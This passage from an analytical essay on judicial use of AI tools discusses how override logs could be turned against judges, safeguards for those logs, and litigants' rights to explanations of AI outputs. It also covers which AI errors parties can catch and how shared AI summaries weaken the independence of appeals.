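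Papagianneas relies on official reports, which show what the judiciary wants from the platforms but not how judges behave when they use them. Luo does not say how many judges changed their rulings after an alert. Chinese courts were hierarchical long before they had this software, and supervision there is meant to prevent corruption and arbitrary rulings as well as to allow political control. The Chinese example therefore proves that courts can build such a system, but other courts that keep logs may not end up with one.

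The risk exists even without AI logs. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) models individual judges' decision patterns from records of their cases, and finds that different judges follow different rules, which produce different outcomes in similar cases. The method can also show whether a judge gives weight to a defendant's race. Defence lawyers would want that information, but so would a minister looking for a reason to remove the judge.

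### Three safeguards and their gaps

A court could publish only totals, such as the share of outputs that its judges together overrode. This protects individual judges in a large court but not in a small one. Suppose three judges with equal caseloads have an average override rate of 20%. A court president who knows that two of them override 10% and 14% of outputs can work out that the third overrides 36%. Totals also hide problems, because the court's average will barely move if one judge in twenty approves everything unread.

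Another safeguard is for the judiciary to hold the logs, rather than a ministry or the supplier. The Court of Justice of the European Union has faced a related question in *Rowicz*, which concerns Polish software, controlled by the executive, that assigns cases to judges. According to Popotas, the Advocate General advised in March 2026 that EU law allows random automated assignment if the system has safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference. By analogy, the important questions about logs are who can look at them and for what purpose. Judicial custody keeps the logs from the minister but not from the court president, who often has more influence over a judge's career. It would not have helped in China, where the supervision that Papagianneas describes takes place largely inside the courts.

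A ban on using the logs in appraisals deals with that influence directly. The court would lose little useful information, because good and poor judges can override equally often, as they did in the American bail study. But the ban works only if the court president never sees the figures, because a president who has seen them cannot forget them when recommending someone for promotion.

The safeguards are stronger when combined. A small statistics unit within the judiciary could hold the logs under code numbers, publish totals only for groups of perhaps ten judges or more, and delete the link to names after a fixed period. Each judge could see their own figures in private, which fits Gaudeul and colleagues' recommendation that decision-makers have access to data on their performance and biases. However, a judge who never reads the drafts would face no consequences from the log, so the courts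 would have to rely on appeals and ordinary disciplinary proceedings to deal with that judge.

Courts can avoid much of the problem by testing how well judges review AI output outside live cases. The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a similar test used in airports, as a model. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. Judges could take the same kind of test on closed cases, using a code number instead of their names. Planting errors in a live ruling would be reckless, because somebody could lose their home if the judge missed one. The court would learn how many errors its judges catch, which it cannot learn from a log of overrides, without recording how any judge decided a real dispute.

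### What the parties have a right to know

Parties to a case can also check AI output, and they have a strong motive to do so. Polish job seekers had almost no chance to check the profiles they were given. Advisers were told to conceal the list of possible answers from them, some job seekers did not know which profile they had received, and none could appeal against it.

Litigants in Europe have more rights, but their scope is unclear. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, start from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles parties to reasons and to see the relevant documents that the court holds. Courts have not yet settled whether an AI summary or score is such a document. The GDPR's right to an explanation would mainly help against "robot judges", unless courts extend the *SCHUFA* ruling to risk scores. The right to an explanation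 in Article 86 of the AI Act fits better because it covers tools that assist a judge. The explanation must include the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the law does not specify what such an explanation must contain. A general explanation describes how the system usually works and how well it performed in tests. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but provides only a general explanation. A specific explanation gives the reasons for one output. For example, INACIA, a Brazilian system, labels a case "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive" and gives reasons for the label.

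A party usually needs a specific explanation to contest an output, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. Suppose a system labels a claim "not grounded in law" because it was late, and the claimant proves it was on time. If the label actually resulted from something else, such as the claimant's clumsy wording, it may stay the same after the correction, because the claimant has refuted only the explanation. This matters less if the judge has to answer the claimant's point personally.

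How much explanation courts owe also depends on why they let people object. A court that allows objections only to correct errors could reasonably save the expense of explaining where objections seldom succeed. But if objecting is part of treating litigants with dignity, courts owe them an explanation even when it will not change the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar tentatively favour a relational theory, which sees litigants as social beings and asks whether they can use the right to object in practice. A forty-page technical document would fail that test for most tenants.

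### Errors a party can catch

As Popotas argues, defendants cannot appeal against the influence of an AI tool they never knew about, but they can still challenge some of the errors it causes. The lawyers in the South African school dispute needed only the ruling and a library to find the false citations. Other errors can be found only if the court discloses more than the ruling.

| Error | What the party needs to see | Can the party catch it? |
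|---|---|---|
| Invented case in a ruling | The ruling | Yes, but only after the decision |
| Someone else's arrest in a risk report | The list of inputs | Yes, often more easily than the judge |
| Argument missing from a summary | The summary | Yes, if it is the party's own argument |
| Tool fails more often for people without a lawyer | Test results from many cases | Not from one case |
| Draft pulled the judge towards a higher award | The judge's earlier note | Rarely, since such notes are usually confidential |

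Parties can help most by noticing what a summary leaves out, which is where judges are weakest. A tenant who wrote three pages about a broken boiler will see at once if the summary doesn't mention it. A defendant likewise knows how often the police have arrested him, so he can recognize a wrong count.

Parties are least useful as a check on AI errors when nobody with a reason to object sees the output. A creditor will not report an error in the creditor's favour, and in a default judgment the debtor is absent. Objecting also takes time and often a lawyer. As a hypothetical example, suppose judges miss 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the parties could recognise 12 of them from the disclosed output, and half of those parties have the means to object. Disclosure then removes 6 errors and leaves 14. The example illustrates why a court cannot leave all the checking to the parties.

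Disclosing AI output to the parties works best before the ruling, when they can correct an error in a summary with a short letter instead of an appeal. This is practical for scores, chronologies and summaries, but harder for draft rulings, because showing the parties a draft would expose the judge's deliberations and invite them to argue with every sentence. For drafts, the court could instead disclose which parts it used a tool for and let the parties challenge the reasons in the final ruling.

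Disclosure can also put pressure on judges to follow the tool's score. A defendant whom the judge detains despite a "low" score will quote the score on appeal, and a prosecutor will do the same when the judge releases someone with a "high" one. Judges can avoid this argument by following the score. Appeal courts could reduce the pressure by treating a departure from the score as neutral and asking only whether the judge's reasons are sound.

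### An appeal that starts from the same summary

An appeal is a second review, and its value depends on how independent it is of the first. The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, a second person checks what the first has decided. In the parallel form, both assess the case without knowing each other's view, so neither judgment influences the other. Appeals are sequential, so the higher court always knows the lower court's decision when it begins its review.

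Shared software weakens the second review further. If a trial judge and an appeal court each independently miss 40% of serious omissions, both will miss 16%. If the appeal judges read the same AI summary as the trial judge and never open the file, they will miss nearly everything the trial judge missed, and the share missed by both will stay close to 40%. Luo reports that appeals in China are becoming less meaningful because rulings already carry "algorithmic legitimacy". The researchers who studied Chinese prosecutors' sentencing software write in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Smart Courts Smart Governance Series* that pressure on the right to a proper defence is perhaps their most troubling finding.

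An appeal court can preserve its independence with fairly little extra work by having at least one of its judges read the parties' original submissions before seeing any AI output, including the AI summary the lower court used. The court has to count that reading time when it decides how many appeals the panel should finish.
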